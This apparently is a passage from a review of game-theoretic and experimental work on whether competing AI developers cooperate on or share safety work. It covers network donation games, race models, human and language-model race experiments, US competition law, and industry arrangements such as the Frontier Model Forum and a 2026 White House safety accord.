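The update rule still matters. Suppose six central players are linked to everyone, and many others are linked only to those six. If players compare themselves with one neighbour at a time, the donation threshold approaches 23 as the outer group grows, while the publishing threshold approaches zero. Under death-birth updating with a large outer group, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favour either donating or publishing.

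When players meet repeatedly, publishing makes it harder to penalise one rival for withholding. McAvoy and colleagues also studied players who give only to neighbours that gave in the previous round, and this reciprocity lowered the thresholds in their examples. They left publishing out of that analysis because a player who provides a public good normally can't deny it to one particular neighbour. A developer could stop publishing when a rival withholds its work, but among ten developers this would also punish the other eight, even if they all share.

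### Cooperation on safety as a whole

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) consider a broader choice than whether to share safety work. A developer cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, which may require delaying a release. Sharing research is one way to make that cooperation more likely.

The argument starts from the usual incentives for companies to make safe products. In AI, customers, courts and regulators may provide too little incentive, because they often can't judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. If being first is valuable, a developer can gain by cutting safety work to move faster, and its rivals then have reason to do the same. They all end up in roughly the same positions relative to each other, but with riskier systems.

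The argument depends on an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may be weak or absent in AI. They also assume that companies are driven only by profit, which they find implausible but useful as a worst case.

In the notation of the first section, if p is the probability that the other developer cooperates, cooperation pays when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Five changes therefore favor cooperation: more trust (p), a larger reward for mutual cooperation (R), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (S), a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator (T), and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates (P). With the payoffs in the first table above, no amount of trust is enough to make cooperation the better choice. If a penalty reduced T from 3 to 1.5, a developer would do better by cooperating if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to cooperate.

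Joint safety research can affect several of these at once. Its results reduce what developers give up by cooperating, and working together shows each developer what the others are doing. Repeated interaction also helps, because the threat of retaliation can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress would weaken this effect, since developers would have fewer chances to respond to one another.

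They offer a reasoned framework but do not measure developers' payoffs. Their examples from other industries suggest that outside enforcement matters. The US nuclear industry's self-regulation has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose sanctions.

### Pacing against catastrophe

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026) shows when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

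Let A and B be the two firms' capabilities. The first firm's profit rate is

exp(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

A rival's progress therefore reduces a firm's profit, but equal progress raises both firms' profits. In the simplest version, disasters occur at a constant hazard rate λ whenever capabilities are above the threshold. The outcomes below assume that both firms start at the threshold. "Pacing" means that they stay there, and "racing" means that both always go at full speed.

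| Hazard | Can lasting pacing be an equilibrium? | Can racing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | no | yes |
| λ between the two values | yes | yes |
| λ above (1 − g)α | yes | no |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 and the hazard is 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 times a firm's current profit rate and racing is worth 0.345. In this middle range, much as in a stag hunt, both firms prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races.

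When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so even a coalition of both would refuse to slow down. The firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, so the conflict is between them and everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted some of the wider losses.

Secrecy can make pacing fail in the middle range. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement gets a payoff of 0.345 if its rival notices at once, but its payoff approaches 0.417 as the rival takes longer to notice. Keeping to the arrangement gives it 0.4, so pacing survives only short delays. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the delay. When the hazard is above the middle range, pacing can survive any delay.

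The model is about the pace of development, and firms in it cannot contribute to safety progress, so we can't use it to predict whether they would share safety work. But if shared research raised g from 0.5 to 0.6, the model's boundaries would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9.

### When safety work also advances capabilities

That calculation assumes shared research speeds up only safety. Some safety work also makes models more capable or useful. Training models on human feedback, for instance, came partly from safety research and helped turn language models into popular products. Askell and colleagues note that code and research results can be hard to separate from a company's product plans.

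This means a developer that shares again loses something for each rival. Suppose five developers are all linked, and each developer that publishes loses 1, plus 0.5 for each rival that uses the method to improve its products. If all four rivals use it, the total loss is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. If each method is worth 3 to a reader, two developers deciding together no longer gain by publishing, although each would have gained 2 without the competitive loss. If they shared only with each other, each would lose 1.5 and receive a method worth 3, so sharing would still be worthwhile.

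The public may also lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends on how far the most advanced firm's capabilities exceed the safety threshold. A method that raised the threshold by one unit and the firm's capabilities by two would increase the risk even if every developer adopted it.

Sharing a method that only helps a lagging firm catch up is harder to judge. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to make cooperation harder, because a small gain in speed can change who leads. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, however, the leader may wait for its rival to catch up so that both can advance at the pace safety allows. Vulnerability reports can also help attackers, which is a reason to share them only within a group, even though this may leave out some developers that need them.

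### Competition law

US competition law affects coalitions because it restricts agreements between competitors, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits those "in restraint of trade". Two developers make an agreement when they decide together what to share, but a developer that publishes a method on its own initiative does not.

Felstead explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Felstead expects most joint testing, incident sharing and joint model development to pass that test, but exchanging release dates or pricing plans could cause legal trouble.

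An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because it resembles a restriction on output. A developer can legally pause on its own or because a law requires it, but a contract between developers to pause together could be illegal whatever its motive. Felstead sees a somewhat better legal argument for an arrangement in which an independent auditor tests every developer's models and all developers pause if any model fails.

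Even when collaboration is lawful, the risk of a lawsuit adds to the cost of forming a coalition. If two developers would each gain 2 from exchanging reports, an expected legal cost above 2 would stop them. A law on cooperative research requires courts to apply the rule of reason to many joint projects and lets participants limit damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. Companies can also ask the authorities for advice in advance, but *Just Security* reports that this often takes months.

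The two federal competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). That July, members of Congress from both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) says the bill would let developers share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses.

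Proposals to let developers slow down together have met more resistance. Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the administration had dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition-law experts on a panel opposed exempting such agreements, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long used safety to justify standards that limited competition.

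Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 already accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, as Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

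## Simulated and experimental AI races

Other studies model AI developers directly in evolutionary games, but the players choose between developing AI safely and unsafely, and nobody shares anything. A real developer could take every precaution without publishing its methods, or publish them and still skip tests to save time. These studies therefore offer some evidence about whether competing developers would do safety work, but little about whether they would share it.

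### The race model

Han, Pereira and colleagues introduced the standard model in *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers race to complete W rounds. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, s. Each round, they divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that always skips safety has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Its unsafe work may also be discovered in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

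In the main examples, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100. The model counts earnings per round, so the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe winner and 150 to an unsafe one, who finishes in two-thirds of the time. The table omits b and c because they are much smaller.

| Disaster risk, p_r | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
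| 0.2 | 50 | 120 | 60 | 0 | both do best by being unsafe |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 0 | stag hunt, imitation favours unsafe |
| 0.9 | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | stag hunt, imitation favours safe |

Two developers earn more by both being safe when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here. In a large unstructured population of imitators, safe development has the higher fixation probability only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between these values the dilemma zone. It is a prisoner's dilemma only below about 0.67. Above that, two developers who had agreed to be safe would have no reason to break the agreement.

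These boundaries are based only on the developers' own earnings. In short races, they stay the same if the developers share the damage from a disaster. The model leaves out harm to the public, and including it would make safe development the better outcome even when the risk of disaster is much lower.

The dilemma zone widens when more than two developers compete, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones. Its upper boundary rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten.

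In very long races, the prize adds little to what developers earn round by round. Han and colleagues found that imitators in these races could choose safety even where taking risks would have earned them more. Players who start safe and then copy their rival's last move do well in long races, but in short ones they respond too late, because the rival's first unsafe round has already put it ahead.

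The model suggests that sharing safety work would matter in a short race only if it made safe development faster, because the cost c has almost no effect. If sharing cut the speed advantage s from 1.5 to 1.2, the risk boundaries would fall to 0.17 and 0.72. Imitators would then favour safety at a risk of 0.75, but at a risk of 0.25, two developers who previously did better if both were unsafe would face a dilemma.

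### Lattices and hubs

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed this race on networks. It compared an unstructured population of 100 players, square lattices of 1,024 players, and scale-free networks of 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours. Each player had one of two strategies, always safe or always unsafe. Players ran a separate two-player race against each neighbour, added up their payoffs, and imitated one another's strategies under the Fermi rule with β = 1. The simulations covered speeds from 1 to 5, disaster risks from 0 to 1, and races of 100 or a million rounds.

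Lattices with four or eight neighbours gave nearly the same results as the unstructured population, except that safe development was slightly more common near the upper boundary of the dilemma zone. The payoffs may explain this. On a four-neighbour lattice, a safe player at the corner of a block has two safe neighbours and earns 100. The unsafe player next to it, with one safe neighbour and three unsafe ones, earns 375(1 − p_r). The unsafe player earns more unless the risk is above about 0.73, which is close to the 0.78 needed without any network. Mistakes in imitation can't help the safe players much either, because with payoffs this large, β = 1 means that players almost always copy a neighbour who earns more. Cooperators on this kind of lattice do worst when imitation is nearly free of mistakes.

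In short races, scale-free networks reduced unsafe development across most speeds and risks, especially when the network had many triangles. As in the earlier models with hubs, a successful hub spreads its strategy to its neighbours, and a safe hub benefits more from being copied than an unsafe one.

| Hub's strategy | Payoff when half its neighbours are safe | Payoff once all its neighbours have copied it |
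|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe | 900 | 600 |

At a risk of 0.4, the second column would be 1,000 and 900, so the safe hub would have a much smaller advantage. This fits the simulations, in which hubs did little for safety at the low-risk end of the dilemma zone. In long races the effect was mixed, and hubs sometimes made unsafe development more common even where safety would have had a higher payoff.

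The benefit of hubs almost disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours. If payoffs are added up instead, a developer with 20 links can win 20 prizes. That might describe a company competing in many separate markets. But if all the leading developers are after the same prize, they are in one race and none of them is a hub.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some players permanently safe. In short races within the dilemma zone, choosing the best-connected players first sharply reduced unsafe development among the rest. In long races, one permanently safe player at the largest hub was usually enough to make all 1,000 players safe, even when taking risks would have earned them more. In an unstructured population, permanently safe players had very little effect.

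Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could focus on a few well-connected developers. That advice depends on how developers are connected and how they imitate each other, and the study measured neither among AI companies. It cites research showing that collaboration between firms and between scientists is very uneven, but companies that collaborate are not necessarily racing each other. The imitation rule is also doubtful, since people in the network experiments paid little attention to what their neighbours earned.

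### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race in pairs. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Each player represented a company. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. In each round, each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

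The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who lost the race kept their points and faced no setback.

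Participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would choose the unsafe option less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results.

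The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against an opponent who is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, that round creates only a 10 percent chance of a setback. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players are always safe and about 7 if both are always unsafe. At every risk level in the experiment, players therefore have a strong incentive to play one unsafe round.

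Participants' choices depended more on what their opponents did. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe were more than twice as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. Participants who chose unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. The estimated effect reversed after rounds in which the participant had been unsafe and the opponent safe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and caution that the associations may not be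 causal.

They also fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. The model reproduced the general pattern across the three risk levels. The best fit needed very noisy imitation, in which a player would copy someone 50 points ahead only 62 percent of the time, whereas imitation in the network simulations was nearly mistake-free. Participants couldn't copy successful players from other pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether people change their behaviour by imitation.

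### Language models in the race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues published *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which language models play the same game. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played two-player races against copies of themselves, with 60 records of play per model. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. People chose unsafe 56 percent of the time.

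GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it didn't play like people. Pham and colleagues grouped the records by their sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, all of which people used. Two patterns covered every game by Claude Opus 5, and three covered 95 percent of those by GPT-5-nano, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the patterns. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. Claude Opus 5 responded mainly to the stated risk, almost always choosing unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

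Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five, for a total of 180 races.

| Model | Unsafe choices, 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, though the theory for short races might suggest they would. But each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs in each round. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing the unsafe option 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. That pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take risks.

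Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues found that an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, could recall the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models above. The races are therefore evidence of how particular models respond to particular instructions, but they provide very little evidence of how companies behave.

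### Races with agreements

Players in all these races choose separately and cannot make promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds agreements between two developers. Before a race, each can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer commits and then skips safety, either an outside institution or its partner can slow it down, though the partner also loses some speed by doing so. Developers that never commit face no penalty.

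The most successful strategy in much of the dilemma zone is to offer a commitment, act safely if the other developer accepts, act unsafely if it refuses, and punish cheating. At a risk of 0.6, two developers who follow this strategy earn 50 each. When one of them meets a developer that refuses, both act unsafely and earn 30, the same as two developers that refuse. Offering to commit therefore loses almost nothing and sometimes gains 20.

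Cheating is the main danger, and how serious it is depends on how much punishing slows the punisher. In one example, punishment cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still wins. If punishing slows the punisher by a full unit, it stops moving, and some cheaters survive in the population. Commitments left developers free to take risks when the danger was low, whereas punishing all unsafe development discouraged risk-taking that would have benefited them.

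These agreements resemble the pairs with a veto in the coalition models, but they are easier to reach because the population has no network and a developer can be safe in its race with one rival and unsafe in its race with another. A company that trains one model for every market has to choose the same level of safety in its races with all its rivals. The 2021 paper models only agreements between two developers and leaves larger ones to future work.

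An agreement to cooperate can also make a race more dangerous. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, models deals in which two developers pool computing power, data and technical findings. With each deal, they release their systems sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Kapelko proposes that an intermediary arrange such deals and tax them to fund that research, but calculates that this would backfire if too much of the research also improved capabilities.

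None of these models includes a coalition of several developers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing work mostly assumes winner-takes-all races, although developers could form consortia or test one another's systems. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) uses an evolutionary model of whether developers follow ethical guidelines, and suggests attempting cooperation in smaller groups, where its cost is low and the perceived risk of failure is high.

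Suppose everyone is unsafe, each pair of neighbours runs a separate race, and a group considers becoming safe together. Under the race payoffs, a member that switches wins nothing from unsafe outsiders, so it gains only if the share of its neighbours inside the group is above (1 − p_r)s. With s = 1.5 and a risk p_r of 0.6, more than 60 percent of its neighbours must be in the group.

| Who races whom | Smallest coalition that gains by becoming safe |
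|---|---|
| Two developers | both |
| Ten developers, a separate race for each pair | seven |
| Ten developers in one race | all ten |

On a four-neighbour lattice, a pair would agree to develop safely only if the risk were above 0.83, and at that level imitators already favour safety without any agreement. A safe developer loses the whole prize to any unsafe rival it faces, so small coalitions are much less useful here than in the donation game.

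If all ten developers are in one race, agreeing to be safe raises each one's payoff from 6 to 10 per round. A developer that broke the agreement would get 60 if the others stayed safe. This assumes the others cannot speed up in response, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

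## Who deals with whom among AI developers

The race models specify in advance which developers compete. To apply network results to real companies, we need to know who deals with whom and what they exchange. By December 2026, several arrangements connected the largest American developers. Nearly all were voluntary, and one was still only a plan.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023, comes closest to a network for sharing safety work. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information: weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to break into a model,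 and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that recipients may use shared information only for safety and security. If members respect that rule, a company that shares doesn't also help its rivals improve their products. The same paper warns that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. In a donation game, each of those fears would raise c, the cost of cooperating.

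The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. It doesn't give the number of reports or name the companies that supplied them. Felstead also found very few public details about how the exchange works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies contribute or a few supply most of the information while the rest mainly read it.

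The Forum has also begun to write common standards, including a scale for rating how much a jailbreak would help a cyberattacker. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until 21 December 2026. It quotes supportive staff from every member except Meta, though that alone doesn't show that Meta objects. Adopting such a scale, like adopting a common safety test, is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma.

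### Tests, talks and pledges

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models and refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in hallucination tests. Anthropic also found weaknesses in OpenAI's models, mostly in areas where OpenAI was already working on improvements.

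This exchange avoided much of what makes a donation game difficult. Anthropic describes the two sets of tests as simultaneous, so neither company had to go first. The tests covered only models already public, and OpenAI found them fairly easy to run. Testing a rival's unreleased model would require more trust.

By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an AI safety standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordinated testing that month. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the companies had been in contact for several weeks and said they did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety.

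The three companies tentatively plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to launch it by early 2027. It would be modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. According to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the plan doesn't yet specify any enforcement powers. Membership was also undecided in September. 李 reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, and that some people in the industry feared the body would create a new barrier to competitors.

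The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more signatories but requires them to do less for one another. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company sets up for itself: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish common standards, which is the part most relevant to sharing.

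On 3 December the signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Some outside bodies deal with several developers. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that five major companies, including xAI, let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It had already reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of Anthropic's models.

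### The resulting network

The Forum and the Accord together include eight companies.

| Company | Forum member | Signed the Accord | Planning the standards body | Took part in the 2025 mutual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | no |
| Amazon | yes | no | no | no |
| Microsoft | yes | no | no | no |
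| Nvidia | no | yes | no | no |
| SpaceX | no | yes | no | no |

If we count two companies as linked when both belong to the Forum or both belong to the Accord, 24 of the 28 possible links exist. The four missing links would connect Amazon and Microsoft to Nvidia and SpaceX. This count is generous, because two companies can belong to the same body without telling each other much.

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum or signed the Accord, and some of the cooperation is directed against Chinese companies. According to the article *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese firms that train models on the outputs of American ones. The bill before Congress on sharing information about security threats would also cover Chinese companies' attempts to extract data, Claims Journal reports. This sharing protects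 the companies' commercial interests as well as the public, so it's weak evidence that they would share other safety work.

Chinese developers count as the Americans' neighbours when the Americans publish a method, but not when they report confidentially to the Forum.

### How it differs from a lattice

This network has eight players, while the simulated lattices had hundreds or thousands. The smallest cluster of cooperators that survived at high temptations on Segovia-Martin's lattice had nine members, one more than this whole network.

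Such a cluster would also have no protected middle, because each company is linked to at least five of the other seven. If any one of them withholds its work, most of the others are linked to a defector.

A lattice also has nothing like the Forum, which passes information between players without being a player itself. A company can prepare a report once, send it to the Forum, and reach five others. Six companies need six connections to the Forum, compared with 15 if each pair dealt directly. Sharing through the Forum therefore takes a company about as much work as publishing, but members can keep the information from outsiders. According to Felstead, however, direct links make it easier to exchange technical expertise and enter binding commitments.

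Unlike players on a lattice, who all face the same payoffs, developers differ in size and in how advanced their safety work is, which can prevent an agreement that would benefit the group. Suppose each of six firms gives up 1 for every other firm it helps. Five of them value each firm's help at 2, but the sixth, the leader, already knows most of what its rivals could tell it and values each firm's help at only 0.8. By joining, the leader would give up 5 and gain 4, so it refuses, although its help would be worth a total of 10 to the others. They could persuade it only by offering something else in return.

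Companies can also choose their links. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* limits admission to companies that can build or deploy advanced models, disclose how they manage the risks and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where other companies agreed to the Accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. In this respect, developers resemble the participants in the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, who kept cooperating at a low benefit-to-cost ratio when they could drop defectors and link to cooperators.

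Some developers try to change the game itself. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the Accord and circulated it before the lunch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it, as Stan describes in *‘This is a start’* (2026). Neither imitation nor best response allows for this, because under both rules players only react to payoffs and strategies that already exist.

Death-birth updating is even further from reality. If a developer failed, rivals might take over its staff and customers, but no copy of a successful rival would appear in its place, leaving seven companies instead of eight. The model could still apply if developers copied the sharing policies of their most profitable competitors. But a developer's profits depend on so many other things that they would be weak evidence of whether its sharing policy was good.

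### Six equal firms

Nobody has measured b or c for any developer, so the following numbers are only an illustration. They are for a hypothetical donation game among six equal firms, in which each firm helps either all its neighbours or none.

For six firms with k neighbours each, the finite-population formula for death-birth updating gives a threshold of 4/(6/k − 2). On a ring, where each firm has two neighbours, the threshold is 4. The denominator is zero with three neighbours and negative with more.

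| Neighbours of each firm | Death-birth: selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds | Two neighbours agree to cooperate if b/c exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | no ratio is enough | 3 |
| 4 | no ratio is enough | 4 |
| 5 (all linked) | no ratio is enough | 5 |

The eight companies in the earlier table don't all have the same number of links, so the calculation has to use coalescence times. With equal weight on every link, t₁ ≈ 6.78, t₂ ≈ 5.78 and t₃ ≈ 6.07. Since t₃ is smaller than t₁, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favor cooperation in this network either.

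Firms can still gain by deciding jointly when all six are linked. By the share-of-neighbours condition, m firms that decide together all gain when b/c exceeds 5/(m − 1). The last two columns show what each firm earns if the group cooperates at b = 2 and c = 1 while the others withhold.

| Firms deciding together | They gain if b/c exceeds | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −3 | 4 |
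| 3 | 2.5 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | – |

Adding developers raises these thresholds if the work reaches all of them. In the eight-company network, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have seven links, two of which are inside their group of three, so they would need a ratio above 3.5 to gain by cooperating on their own. The six Forum members would need a ratio above 1.4. If four Chinese developers joined the original six and all ten were linked, six firms deciding together would need a ratio above 9/5, or 1.8, instead of 1.

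### Which groups would hold together

A group that gains by cooperating may still fall apart if a member can do better by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett analysed this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A country that cuts pollution bears the cost while other countries share the benefit, and there is no world government to force it to keep a treaty. An agreement is self-enforcing in Barrett's sense if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A country considering leaving takes into account that the remaining members will then reconsider what is best for them.

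In the earlier example of six firms, with b = 2 and c = 1, each member of a group of four earns 1. If one leaves, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing to cooperate, so they stop, and the firm that left earns nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to stay.

A group of five is unstable. If one member leaves, the remaining four still gain by cooperating, so they continue, and the firm that left receives 8 instead of 3. For the same reason, neither outsider wants to join a group of four, so four firms cooperate and the other two free-ride.

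The free riders earn eight times as much as the members, so every firm would prefer to free ride, and the theory doesn't determine which firms will. Four real companies belong to both the Forum and the Accord, but that is a coincidence, because the ratio of 2 is arbitrary and a different ratio gives a group of a different size.

| b/c | Firms in the stable group | Share of the gains from full cooperation | Total payoff lost to free riding, with c = 1 |
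|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 83% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 67% | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | 100 |

As help becomes more valuable, fewer firms are needed to make cooperation worthwhile for those who take part, and the rest can leave the work to them. Barrett found a similar pattern among countries, where agreements attract many members mainly when they add little to what countries would do anyway. In the coalition models, by contrast, making help more valuable never made agreement harder, because nobody could hold out hoping that others would cooperate without them.

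Publishing has the same problem at lower ratios. Suppose each firm loses C = 1 once by publishing its work, and each of the others gains 2 from it. If two firms publish, they earn 1 each, and the four that only read earn 4 each. If either publisher stopped, the other would stop too, so both continue. A third firm would lose 1 by joining them and gain nothing.

These groups hold together only because their members anticipate how others would react if they left. In the model of Das Bairagya and colleagues, players treat everyone else's strategy as fixed, so the group of four at b = 2 would break up. One member deciding alone would gain 5 by defecting, two deciding together would gain 3 each, and three would gain 1 each. Barrett's test also applies only to members who leave openly. A firm that stayed in the group of four but secretly withheld its work would earn 6 instead of 1.

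### Repeated dealing, monitoring and exclusion

Developers deal with one another repeatedly, so a firm that withholds now may lose help later. Suppose all six firms cooperate, with b = 2 and c = 1, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Each earns 5 per round. A firm that withholds earns 10 once, and then nothing if the other five respond by stopping for good. It does better by cooperating if

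5/(1 − δ) > 10,

which means that δ must be above 0.5. In a group of four, a member would give up 1 per round to earn 6 once, so δ would have to be above 0.83. Under this threat, larger groups are easier to sustain.

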